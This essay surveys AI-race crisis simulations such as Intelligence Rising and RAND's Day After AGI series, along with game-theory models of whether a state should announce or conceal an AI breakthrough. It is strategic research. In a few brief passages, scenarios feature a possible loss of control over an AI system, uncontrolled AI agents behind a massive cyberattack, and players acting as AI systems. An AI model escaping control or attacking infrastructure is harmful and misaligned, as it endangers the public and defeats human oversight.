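# Announcing or Concealing an AI Breakthrough in Crisis Simulations

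## The exercises and how players learn of a breakthrough

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated game in which people play governments, companies or other organisations, discuss a scenario and state how they would respond. Armies have long rehearsed wars this way, and emergency planners use the same method for floods, epidemics and cyberattacks. Since about 2020, several research groups have built exercises around a race to very advanced AI, usually with the United States and China as the main rivals, and in many of them one side gets ahead.

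The facilitator runs the exercise and decides the effects of the players' actions. If a team orders a cyberattack, the facilitator decides whether it works and who notices. During play, organisers also give the players injects, which are pieces of news or intelligence such as a press report, a spy agency's memo or a request from the head of a company. In a game about AI, an inject is often the only way a team can find out what a rival has built.

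In these games, a breakthrough is a capability advance large enough that a rival would change its policy if it believed the advance was real. The definition includes belief because players react to what they think a rival has. Disclosure is the deliberate release of information about a breakthrough to the public or to another government. Concealment is keeping the breakthrough, or the work toward it, from rivals, the public or one's own government. A leak is an unauthorised release that makes concealed information public.

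### The advance in question

Most of the exercises concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, though there is no agreed definition. RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments, has run the largest series of these games. Its report *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains that some definitions require a system to perform every intellectual task that a person can, at human level or better, while others stress how quickly such a system could reach superhuman levels.

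Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report that players' views of how much time they had to act depended on how each defined AGI. A player who thinks of AGI as a very able workforce may take a rival's success as bad economic news, with years left to catch up, while one who expects a rapid climb to superhuman ability may think the race is nearly over.

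The most advanced level in the game Intelligence Rising is radically transformative AI, which is defined by having effects comparable to those of the industrial revolution, whereas AGI is usually defined by what a system can do. Teams reach this level under the rules of the game, so the facilitator knows whether a team has it. In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, a company claims to have AGI, and the players must decide whether to believe the claim.

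### What such a game can show

Smith and colleagues defend gaming as a way to explore a policy problem when analysts do not yet know which factors matter or how they relate. The players' arguments reveal those factors. If former officials cannot agree on a response until they learn whether the rival's system works, then verification is important to the problem, which an analyst working alone might have missed. Players can also make moves that the designers never thought of, and a game can reveal that a government has no plan for some contingency.

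An exercise cannot show how likely a real government is to act the same way. Players know that nobody will die and that no voters are watching. They compress weeks of diplomacy into an afternoon, often without the staff, allies and old grudges that real leaders have. Two groups can also respond differently to the same scenario update because of one persuasive player. Rich Girven, who wrote about the series for RAND in October 2025, describes its goal as "not prediction but preparedness."

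### Intelligence Rising

Of the exercises, Intelligence Rising gives players the most control over what their rivals know. Typically, four or more teams represent governments, such as the United States and China, and technology companies, such as Google, Microsoft, Baidu or Tencent. Over a number of turns, they compete for the researchers, computing power and data that drive AI progress as they move toward radically transformative AI. Each turn, a team takes two policy actions, which it can carry out openly or secretly. It can also choose whether to keep its research secret.

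Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk offers the game to other organisations on its *Intelligence Rising* page. According to that page, a session usually has four to twelve players and lasts about four hours. The centre has run the game with successive groups of doctoral students in AI and at leading AI laboratories. The organisers evaluate it by surveying participants before and after play, observing the game and asking the facilitator for an assessment.

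The game's designers later analysed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. They had built the game to explore plausible futures and to make players more aware of the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. The second purpose is reasonable for a teaching tool, but it means the designers were not neutral about what players should take away.

### RAND's Day After AGI series

RAND adapted its exercises from its older Day After format, which puts officials in the middle of a crisis and then asks what they wish they had prepared. A session takes two hours and needs 10 to 16 people, who do not have to prepare. In the runs that Smith and colleagues describe, the players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that makes recommendations to the president. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who has called the meeting. Each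 player represents a department's interests but does not have to imitate any real holder of the post.

The session has two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the team on intelligence reports and public information about a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world otherwise much like the present one. The players question the expert, and the facilitator then leads a discussion of their objectives, the options their fictional staff have drawn up and the likely consequences. In the second turn, the expert returns with news, usually that the crisis has worsened. The team repeats the discussion and reviews its first answers. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis and ask what could have prevented it. Notetakers record the judgments the discussion depended on, along with any capabilities and plans the players wanted but lacked.

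RAND writes the scenario before play begins, so the news in the second turn is the same whether a team recommends a blockade or a summit in the first.

Girven counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours each, the sessions averaged about 13 players. By July 2026, RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* gave the total on its web page as "hundreds" of simulations. The published reports cover individual scenarios. Predd and colleagues cover six runs of Two Moonshots, and Smith and colleagues cover four runs of Robot Insurgency, which begins with a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants, in which a pandemic starts with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus.

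Two Moonshots is the only one of these three scenarios that centres on a rival's progress toward AGI. In the first turn, the US intelligence community reports to the players that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company has crossed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI, and it asks the US government for direct support.

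RAND's descriptions differ on how players learn of China's programme, a minor detail for most purposes but an important one for disclosure. Girven writes that China "announces" it, while Predd and colleagues have players learn of it through American intelligence. Players could reasonably respond differently to the two versions, because a government that announces a plan wants others to know about it, while one whose plan is discovered through espionage may have wanted to keep it secret. The after-action report's version is safer to rely on because the report is the formal record of the six runs.

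RAND has also built Breakwater, a game for two players, which departs from the committee format.

In a set of European exercises, the gap in knowledge was instead between a government and the company that built the AI system. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe these exercises in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. Senior officials from three countries played a national cabinet in a crisis. The cabinet depended on what the developer chose to share, so the company could conceal information from the government.

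### Exercises outside RAND

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a single workshop, held in Washington on 8 April 2025 alongside a symposium at Johns Hopkins University. Participants played American departments and agencies, including the State Department and the CIA, and foreign actors, including China. The organisers opened with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control over an AI system at a leading laboratory. They then added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that China had discovered AGI. The players had to decide how far to trust incomplete information and what response would be proportionate. The institute's account lists the questions that teams struggled with but not the teams' moves, so it is good evidence that the problem was difficult but reveals little about how China's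 players reacted.

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group best known for the written scenario *AI 2027*, runs an exercise in which players act as governments, AI companies and AI systems. Play is free-form, so a government can spy on a foreign laboratory, and an employee can leak a company's secrets to the press.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran two games in early 2023 that are relevant here for their method, though they did not involve AGI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers in which some players knew how far their rival had built AI into its armed forces and others did not.

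### Who controls the news

The exercises differ most in who decides whether a team learns of a breakthrough. The table shows how players learn of one in each exercise.

| Exercise | Who plays | How the advance becomes known | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Government and company teams | A team acts or publishes openly, or its secret work comes to light | The players, with the facilitator ruling on consequences |
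| RAND, Two Moonshots, first turn | US officials | Intelligence inject about a Chinese programme | The organisers |
| RAND, Two Moonshots, second turn | US officials | An American company approaches its own government with a claim | The organisers |
| RAND's European exercises | A national cabinet | The developer tells the government what it chooses to tell | The developer in the scenario |
| Institute for Security and Technology | US agencies and foreign actors, including China | Ambiguous intelligence inject about possible Chinese AGI | The organisers |
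| AI Futures Project | Governments, companies and AI systems | Players' own moves, which can include espionage and leaks | The players, with the facilitator ruling on consequences |
| CSIS | One state facing a scripted rival | Intelligence estimate of the rival's military AI | The organisers |

When organisers control the news, every group starts from the same facts, so a difference between two runs must come from the people in the room or from small changes in the script. The drawback is that nobody makes choices for the rival. In Two Moonshots, no Chinese team decided whether to reveal or hide China's programme, so players can only speculate about why a fictional government let it become known. In the second turn the American side holds the claimed breakthrough, and the players could recommend announcing it or keeping it quiet, but no rival team will respond to their choice.

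Letting players control disclosure restores the strategic choice but makes outcomes harder to compare. If games in which a team hid its research ended in conflict more often than games in which it published, secrecy might have caused the conflict. It is just as possible that the team hid its research because relations had already gone bad, and a team's reasons for choosing secrecy can themselves affect the ending. The effect of secrecy is also hard to observe, because a perfectly hidden advance gives rivals nothing to react to except silence, and the facilitator may be the only person who knows about it.

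Injects also vary in how much doubt they leave. The Institute for Security and Technology deliberately made the intelligence in its exercise ambiguous. Robot Insurgency withholds the attacker's identity in the first turn and confirms in the second that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible. In Two Moonshots, players had to judge whether the technical claims behind the Chinese timetable and the American company's request were true. Officials who doubt a report are responding to a different situation from officials who accept it, even if they received the same information.

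### How far the evidence reaches

Intelligence Rising has the longest published record, and the people who designed the game also facilitated it and analysed the results. A facilitator decides what players' actions cause, so one who expects secrecy to end badly can unintentionally make rulings that produce that finding. Only 17 of the 43 games have documentation forms, and for the other 26, general statements about what "usually" happened rely more heavily on the facilitators' recollection. Still, people who have watched dozens of groups play the same game have seen things that no outsider has, and their judgment deserves about as much weight as that of experienced practitioners in other fields.

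The players were also unrepresentative of future decision-makers. Many Intelligence Rising players already worked on AI risk or cared about it. RAND looked for officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then widened the search to agencies with national security duties. It also invited policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. Such people may be quicker than an ordinary cabinet to take a claimed breakthrough seriously, and perhaps to suspect it.

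The makeup of the groups varied across the four Robot Insurgency runs. Fifty people took part, 33 of them analysts from RAND or elsewhere. The third run had 12 participants, of whom 11 were analysts, nine of them junior. All 11 people in the fourth run were current or former government principals or staff. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion. The runs are therefore more like four related discussions than one experiment repeated four times, and a finding that "participants in all exercises" shared carries more weight than one from a single session.

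In the RAND runs with published designs, all the players are on one side, and the script supplies any Chinese action. A team of American officials may predict, perhaps accurately, that Beijing would treat an announcement as a threat, but this is still an American view of China. Intelligence Rising has the advantage of a live team playing the rival, although that team's players are often not from the country they represent.

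### The nearest thing to a controlled test

None of these exercises compared disclosure with concealment under otherwise equal conditions. The CSIS games came closest. Their 29 players each had at least ten years of experience in national security. They played Green State, whose small treaty ally, Orange State, has a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple are both nuclear powers. The organisers assigned players at random to two groups in separate rooms and gave both the same account of the crisis, military balance and objectives. Only the intelligence estimate differed. One group learned the extent of Purple's military AI relative to Green's, and the other did not.

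Purple's moves followed a script that escalated from a standoff to strikes on Green's forces, whatever the players did. Wargamers call this a "1.5-sided" design. In the first round, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24, six each of diplomatic, informational, military and economic measures. CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups' choices. More than 60% of the players in each group combined several kinds of measure.

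The conversations differed. Players who lacked the information wanted more diplomatic contact and thought that a mutual understanding of both sides' AI would make the crisis more stable. This fits the common view that uncertainty about a rival is dangerous, but it is only suggestive, because players in the same room had talked to one another and their opinions were not independent. The differences in conversation also did not lead to measurably different choices in that round.

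The lack of a difference is also weak evidence. If the 29 players split about evenly, a test on a single yes-or-no choice would reliably detect only a gap of roughly 45 percentage points or more. It would probably miss a change that moved one player in five, though a shift of that size would matter a great deal in a real crisis.

The larger obstacle is that knowing about a capability is different from having a rival disclose it. Green's informed players learned about Purple's AI from their own intelligence service, so they had no reason to ask what Purple hoped to gain by telling them, or whether it was bluffing. Nor had the uninformed players caught Purple hiding something. The capability also differed in kind from a breakthrough, because a rival can spread AI through its military networks to a greater or lesser extent. No player faced a sudden advance that might leave Green permanently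 behind.

A direct test could keep most of this design. Every group would face the same rival with the same breakthrough, and only the page reporting it would differ. One group would read a public announcement by the rival, another a finding by Green's spies, and a third a leak from the rival's laboratory, while the last would be told nothing. The test would need far more than 29 players and, in at least some runs, a live rival team, because a scripted rival cannot respond to players' attempts to reassure it.

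## How a rival interprets an announcement, a silence or a leak

Four pages that report the same breakthrough in different ways would probably lead a rival to different decisions, because each gives it different grounds for believing the breakthrough is real. A small model of the rival's choice makes this precise and separates belief from the other factors that determine whether a state attacks.

### When a preventive attack pays

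A preventive attack is an attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage. Against an AI programme, it could be a cyberattack or the sabotage of a data centre as well as an air strike. Suppose that one state leads in AI and that its rival believes, with probability p, that the leader has a decisive breakthrough. An attack works with probability s. If the breakthrough is real and the attack works, the rival avoids a loss L. The attack costs the rival C, including any retaliation, whether or not there was a breakthrough to destroy. On average, then, an attack averts a loss of p × s × L, and the rival gains from attacking when

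p × s × L > C

Dividing both sides by s × L gives the belief above which an attack pays: C / (s × L).

As an illustration with invented numbers, let p = 0.3, s = 0.5, L = 100 and C = 20. An attack would avert an average loss of 15 at a cost of 20, so the rival holds back. It would attack if its belief p rose above 20 / (0.5 × 100) = 0.4.

Some strategists expect real states to pass this threshold. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage its project. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists the premises behind the idea, including that China would sabotage an American project to avoid being disempowered and that the United States would back down rather than risk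 a world war. Both premises depend on what China believes. If the United States hid its project well, China would not know there was anything to sabotage, while a false alarm could provoke the same sabotage as a real breakthrough.

Different ways of preventing an attack also change different terms of the condition. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller distinguishes protection, threats of punishment and reassurance. A state that hardens, hides or duplicates its facilities lowers s. A state that threatens retaliation raises C, although the threat is weak against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. Reassurance and rewards lower p or L. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint,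 assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war, which amounts to changing every term except C.

These measures can interfere with one another. A hidden facility is harder to hit, but the rival also has less evidence of what is inside and may take the hiding as a sign of a breakthrough.

L is the hardest term to estimate, partly because it depends on what the rival thinks AGI is. The players' sense of urgency in RAND's Two Moonshots also depended on this. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that leads in AI do not last, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. If a short-lived lead halves L to 50, the threshold doubles to 0.8. However, the gap between known systems is a poor guide to the value of a sudden advance that a laboratory has kept secret.

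### How news changes the belief

News raises the rival's belief in a breakthrough if it is more likely to appear when the breakthrough is real than when it is not. The rival's starting belief of 0.3 is equivalent to expecting 30 of 100 leaders in the same position to have a breakthrough. If a laboratory with a breakthrough stops publishing its research 80% of the time, and a laboratory without one does so 50% of the time for ordinary commercial reasons, then 24 of those 30 leaders go silent, as do 35 of the other 70. Of the 59 silent leaders, 24 have a breakthrough, so silence raises the rival's belief to 24/59, or 0.41, which is just over the threshold.

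A leak is stronger evidence of a breakthrough if leaks rarely occur without one. Suppose a leak appears 60% of the time when the breakthrough is real and 10% of the time when it is not, because some leaks are mistaken or forged. Of 100 cases, 30 are real and 18 of those produce a leak, as do 7 of the other 70, so a leak raises the rival's belief from 0.3 to 18/25, or 0.72. If the laboratory had already gone silent, and silence does not affect the chance of a leak in either case, the belief reaches 0.80.

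The table applies the same arithmetic to all 100 leaders and counts how many the rival would attack under each kind of news.

| What the rival can learn | Its belief afterwards | Leaders it attacks, out of 100 | Of those, leaders with no breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| The truth, with proof | 1 or 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Whether the laboratory has gone silent | 0.41 if silent, 0.15 if not | 59 | 35 |
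| Whether there is a leak | 0.72 with a leak, 0.16 without | 25 | 7 |

In this example, a rival that learns nothing never attacks, because its suspicion stays below the threshold for attacking. Proof leads to 30 attacks, all on real breakthroughs. Silence is worst, because most of the leaders that the rival attacks have no breakthrough to destroy. But after silence, attacking averts a loss of 20.3 and brings a loss of 20, so a rival even slightly reluctant to start a war would not attack on silence alone.

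In the same collection as Mueller, Kreps argues that the main danger is the long ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states cannot observe one another's capabilities and may miscalculate. She concludes that a faster and more transparent race could be safer. The table supports part of her argument. Proof stops a rival from attacking leaders that have no breakthrough, but it also leads the rival to attack some leaders it would have left alone if it were uncertain. Whether transparency reduces the total number of attacks depends on the rival's initial belief that a leader has a breakthrough. If that belief were 0.5, the rival would attack all 100 leaders without any news, but only the half with real breakthroughs if it had proof.

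The 80% and 50% figures are also the rival's own estimates, and people in the same government may disagree about them. The essay *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that military planners, intelligence analysts, laboratory scientists and political leaders understand uncertainty differently, and that one side's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other. An analyst who thinks that ordinary laboratories also go silent 80% of the time would still be at 0.3 after a silence. A colleague who thinks they do so only 20% of the time would move to 0.63 and recommend an attack.

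Reassuring evidence lowers the rival's belief in a breakthrough by the same rule. If inspectors verify the limits of the leader's system and the belief falls to 0.1, an attack would avert an expected loss of only 5 while causing a loss of 20, so the rival no longer has a motive to attack. To lower the belief from 0.3 to 0.1, the evidence must be about four times likelier if there is no breakthrough than if there is one. To lower it to 0.1 from 0.72, its level after the leak, the evidence must be about 23 times likelier. Evidence that would have reassured the rival before a leak can therefore be far too weak afterwards.

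### Why timing matters

An attack becomes less useful once the leader starts using its system, because by then the leader may have copies in many places or be using the system for defence. Suppose that s falls from 0.5 to 0.2. At p = 0.9, an attack averts a loss of 18 but causes the rival a loss of 20, so even a rival that is almost certain of the breakthrough has no reason to attack. At p = 1, it would only break even.

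A leader that proves its breakthrough before deployment thus raises the rival's belief at the worst time, when an attack would avert a loss of 50. Waiting until the system is in use removes the rival's motive to attack. But a rival that understands this will expect a leader with a breakthrough to stay silent until deployment, which makes silence more suspicious and gives the rival a reason to act early.

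Research on nuclear weapons supports the same conclusion. Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe modelled a strong state that receives unreliable intelligence about a weaker state's weapons programme. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) summarises their result as showing that the programme's estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than its mere existence.

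The simple condition compares attacking with never attacking, but a rival can also wait for better information. After the silence, attacking at once brings an average gain of only 0.3. Waiting to see whether a leak appears, and attacking only if one does, brings an average gain of about 6 if an attack is still as likely to work. The rival should therefore wait unless it thinks there is less than about a 6% chance that an attack will still be as likely to work after the wait. In real crises, the rival may have another reason to hurry, since the leader might retaliate more effectively once it has a working system.

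### Words, proof and costly signals

The leader chooses what to say, so its statements are a different kind of evidence from a leak or an intercepted message. A leader that fears attack will deny having a breakthrough whether or not it has one, so the denial gives the rival no reason to change its belief. Such a denial is cheap talk, a statement that is as easy for a dishonest speaker to make as for an honest one, and so proves little. Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the listener to know the truth, as when two ships radio their headings to avoid a collision. Rivals in a race often lack that common interest.

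The Soviet missile boasts of the 1950s show that a claim made without evidence can still do harm. In October 1957, as Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev declared that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages." The Soviet leadership hoped the United States would believe it was far behind and give up. The US Air Force already estimated privately that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. The boast fitted an existing fear and came with no evidence that would have shown American officials how small the Soviet force really was.

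A costly signal can be convincing because a dishonest sender loses more by sending it than an honest one does. Suppose that looking harmless is worth 20 to any leader that fears attack. A leader without a breakthrough loses 5 by publicly halting training for six months, while a leader with one loses 30 because it gives up a valuable lead. Only the leader without a breakthrough will halt, so a rival that observes the halt can relax. If both leaders lost 5, both would halt and the rival would learn nothing. The rival also has to be able to check that training has really stopped. A public promise can become a costly signal in a similar way if breaking it would damage the leader politically at home.

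When a claim can be proved, a rival can draw conclusions from silence. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed sellers who know the quality of their goods and can withhold evidence of it but cannot fake it. The seller with the best goods reveals their quality. Buyers then assume that any goods without evidence are worse than the best, so the seller of the second-best goods reveals too, and so on down the scale, until buyers assume that a silent seller has the worst goods. For an AI leader that fears attack, the worst news to reveal is a decisive breakthrough. Leaders without one would hurry to prove that they had none, and the rival would conclude that any leader still silent had one.

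In the worked example, half of the harmless laboratories stay silent, so silence raises the rival's belief only from 0.3 to 0.41. If openness became normal and only 10% of them stayed silent, silence would raise it to 0.77. Each harmless laboratory that opens up makes the remaining silent ones look more dangerous, including those with innocent reasons for silence.

AI rivals may not reach the full Grossman and Milgrom result, for several reasons. The result requires that disclosure do the leader little harm, but a laboratory that opens its systems to inspection may also help spies and attackers. The rival also has to be sure that the leader has evidence to offer, but a government may not know what its own companies have built. The largest problem is that a laboratory can demonstrate a system it has much more easily than it can show that it has no better one elsewhere. Kreps points out that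 AI progress lies in data, proprietary code and private computing clusters, with nothing as visible as a missile count. She suggests that states could signal restraint without intrusive inspection by tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring energy use. These measures could reveal a large training run, but they would be less likely to reveal a new method that needs little computing power.

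The rival must also guess the leader's motive. If the leader wants to frighten its rival into concessions, it would benefit from showing a breakthrough, so its silence suggests that it has none. If it fears a preventive attack, its silence suggests that it has a breakthrough to hide. Two careful officials can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same report of a silent laboratory.

### Why proof may not prevent a war

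*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational states might fight even though a deal would leave both better off. States have private information about their capabilities and resolve, along with an incentive to misrepresent it, and they may be unable to commit credibly to keeping a bargain that both prefer.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and war would cost each of them 10. Each can expect 40 from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each side more than 40. But if one of them secretly has a stronger army, it will demand more, and the other cannot tell whether the demand is a bluff. Powell (2006) describes a trade-off between risk and return, because a more generous offer is more likely to avert war but leaves less for the state that makes it. Verified information about capabilities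 helps because both sides can then agree on what each could expect from a war.

Commitment problems persist even when both sides know the facts. Suppose a leader and a rival are competing for a prize worth 100 points, fighting takes 10 points from each, and both know that a breakthrough will soon raise the leader's chance of victory from 50% to 90%. The rival can expect 40 points from fighting now and none from fighting later. The leader could promise it 45 points to wait, and both would gain, since the leader would keep 55 instead of the 40 it could expect from war. But once the leader is strong, it could offer 1 point, and the rival would do better to accept than to fight. Knowing this, the rival attacks now. Proof that the breakthrough is genuine makes an attack more likely, because it confirms that power is about to shift.

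*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems are the greater danger. If that is right, the leading state can prove it is telling the truth and still provoke an attack. To prevent one, it would also need to show that it will not exploit its new strength, and inspecting its AI cannot establish that.

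### When rivals race instead of attacking

A rival that decides against attacking may try to catch up, and what it knows about the leader affects how many risks it takes. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety σ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is x − σ, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability σ and otherwise causes a disaster.

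A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues then worked out what the teams would do in three cases: when no team knows any team's capability, including its own; when each team knows only its own; and when every team knows all the teams' capabilities. They suggest that the first case is close to the real position of AI teams, which know their resources but not how hard the problem is.

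Suppose two teams have full information, and the leader chooses safety σ and is ahead in capability by Δ. To overtake it, the laggard would have to cut its safety to just below σ − Δ, which would make winning worth about σ − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)σ to the laggard. The leader can raise its safety until these values are equal, which happens at σ = Δ/e. With e = 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader takes only 30% of full precautions, and the chance of disaster is 70%. A leader with a gap of 1 or more can take full precautions.

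When each team knows only its own capability, a weak team takes large risks. The winner is then dangerous only if every team is weak. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Enmity and μ | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| e = 1, μ = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
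| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. But when enmity is lower and skill matters little, as in the third row, teams that know one another's capabilities take fewer risks than teams that know only their own. The abstract's claim that the danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities is therefore too broad.

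In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues change that assumption by adding luck. Their model has two states and a number m for how decisive a lead is. A state whose score is higher by 0.2 wins about 55% of the time when m = 1, 77% when m = 6 and 98% when m = 20. As m grows without limit, their model becomes the earlier one.

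Public information can be more dangerous than private information in nearly decisive races, but it is safer in races where luck plays a larger part. With e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, the switch comes at m = 6. Two states that know they are evenly matched cut corners only if a small gain in speed is likely to win the race. Once luck matters more, they have little to gain from recklessness and quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability respond more slowly, because the leader is usually far enough ahead that a little luck hardly changes its chances.

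The two papers therefore disagree less than their abstracts suggest. At the values where Emery-Xu and colleagues find the switch, the formulas for a fully decisive race give about a 49% chance of disaster whether capabilities are public or private. Even in this limiting case, which should favour secrecy, public information is not much worse at those values.

A government deciding whether to disclose a breakthrough needs to judge how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate low decisiveness with early research and high decisiveness with the final stages or with improvements to a known technology. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results on fission. As the uncertainty fell, the United States spent heavily, concealed its work and accepted more risk.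 In their 2023 paper, they warned that hype about language models could make the race seem more decisive than it was. In the 2025 collection, Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, while Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away. On this model, Brundage's forecast gives a government reason to worry about disclosing that the race is close, while Kreps's gives it reason to welcome openness.

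### How far to trust the race models

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four historical cases, one for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private information. The missile race is their example of a large gap with private information, and the satellite race is their example of a small gap with public information. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States gave its own satellite programme higher priority and reached orbit four months later. The two cases are hard to separate, because they involved the same two states in the same month and a rocket that could launch a satellite was also evidence about missiles. South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to race, is a better example of successful concealment. Four chosen cases can illustrate how the model works but cannot show whether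 it is right.

Both models also make strong assumptions. They fix what each side knows in advance, so no state can announce, bluff, spy or leak. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave these actions for future work. The models assume that the two sides are equally hostile and that neither can drop out. In the basic versions, only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's tests also cause harm, the risk rose, because each state bore only part of the consequences of its own carelessness. In another model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard will not use a risky technology unless it catches up, provided that it is weak or the rivals are only moderately hostile. If hostility is intense, a wide gap may be more dangerous than a narrow one.

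States can also make deals. In *The IAEA Solution*, a leader shares some of its discoveries with a laggard that agrees in return not to pursue one kind of technology. The pact is self-enforcing when both sides gain more by keeping it than by breaking it, so it does not rely on the kind of promise that fails in Fearon's account.

Neither race model includes a preventive attack, and the danger in both is an accident. A large, visible lead is the safe case in these models, because the laggard gives up and the leader can take its time. In the attack condition, the same lead means a high p and a high L, and the laggard has the most to lose by waiting. A leader that proves it is far ahead might therefore lower the risk of an accident but raise the risk of war.

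### Believing that the other side will hold back

Two game-theory papers from RAND concern the rival's belief about what the leader will choose to do, rather than what it can do. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme without knowing the other's choice. Accelerating improves a country's chance of being first, but if either country accelerates, both are harmed when AGI arrives, for example by an accident or the spread of new weapons.

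Suppose, with invented numbers again, that being first is worth 100 and being second 20, and that a country that develops normally against an accelerating rival has a 30% chance of being first. Acceleration then raises a country's average payoff by 16 before counting the shared cost. If that cost is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if both held back. If the cost is 20, a country should hold back if it expects its rival to do so, but accelerate if it expects its rival to accelerate, because it will then suffer the shared cost anyway.

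In the second case, the country should hold back only if it thinks the rival is more than 80% likely to do the same, since the gain of 16 is then smaller than the expected increase in cost. A leak about a secret crash programme could easily push its estimate below that level. Abraham and colleagues conclude that verification and credible signals make cooperation more likely. In their repeated version of the game, each country can punish the other for accelerating, but only if it can detect the acceleration. They assume that both countries have the same information about payoffs, risks and probabilities, and leave private information and differing perceptions to later research. Their model can show why it matters to know the rival's choice, but not how a government should interpret a suspicious silence.

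Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a bleaker game between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but sabotage is the better choice for each side whatever the other does, so news that a rival intends to cooperate does not change that choice. Root finds that adding decisive new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes strengthens the incentives to compete. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control. A government that wants its openness to reassure a rival therefore needs the rival to fear those shared risks too.

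## Announcing a breakthrough

A team announcing a breakthrough may only claim to have a new system, or it may also let outsiders test the system or publish research that lets others build their own. In the worked example of silences and leaks, news changed only what the rival believed about the leader. Published research also changes how far behind the rival is, and these two changes can have opposite effects on what the rival does.

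### Open research in Intelligence Rising

An independent party held structured interviews with the three lead facilitators of Intelligence Rising about what they had seen in 43 games. The facilitators reported that public research almost always set off a race between the companies. A published advance also let several teams reach radically transformative AI together. In quite a few games, the team in second place attacked the front-runner.

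An outside questioner can press facilitators on vague claims, which partly reduces the concern that they were judging their own game. But the outsider had little to work with beyond the facilitators' memories and notes, and the findings are still impressions of how often something happened.

Companies have good reasons to speed up after a competitor publishes. The publication proves that the advance is possible, so they no longer risk spending resources on a dead end, and it may show them how to achieve it. Teams in the game also draw on the same limited resources, and a company that waits may lose them to competitors.

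The effect of open research is harder to estimate because companies may have raced in most games anyway. If they raced in nine out of ten games with secret research, open research could have caused at most one extra race per ten games. The rules also encourage haste. According to TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the game assumes that extremely powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous.

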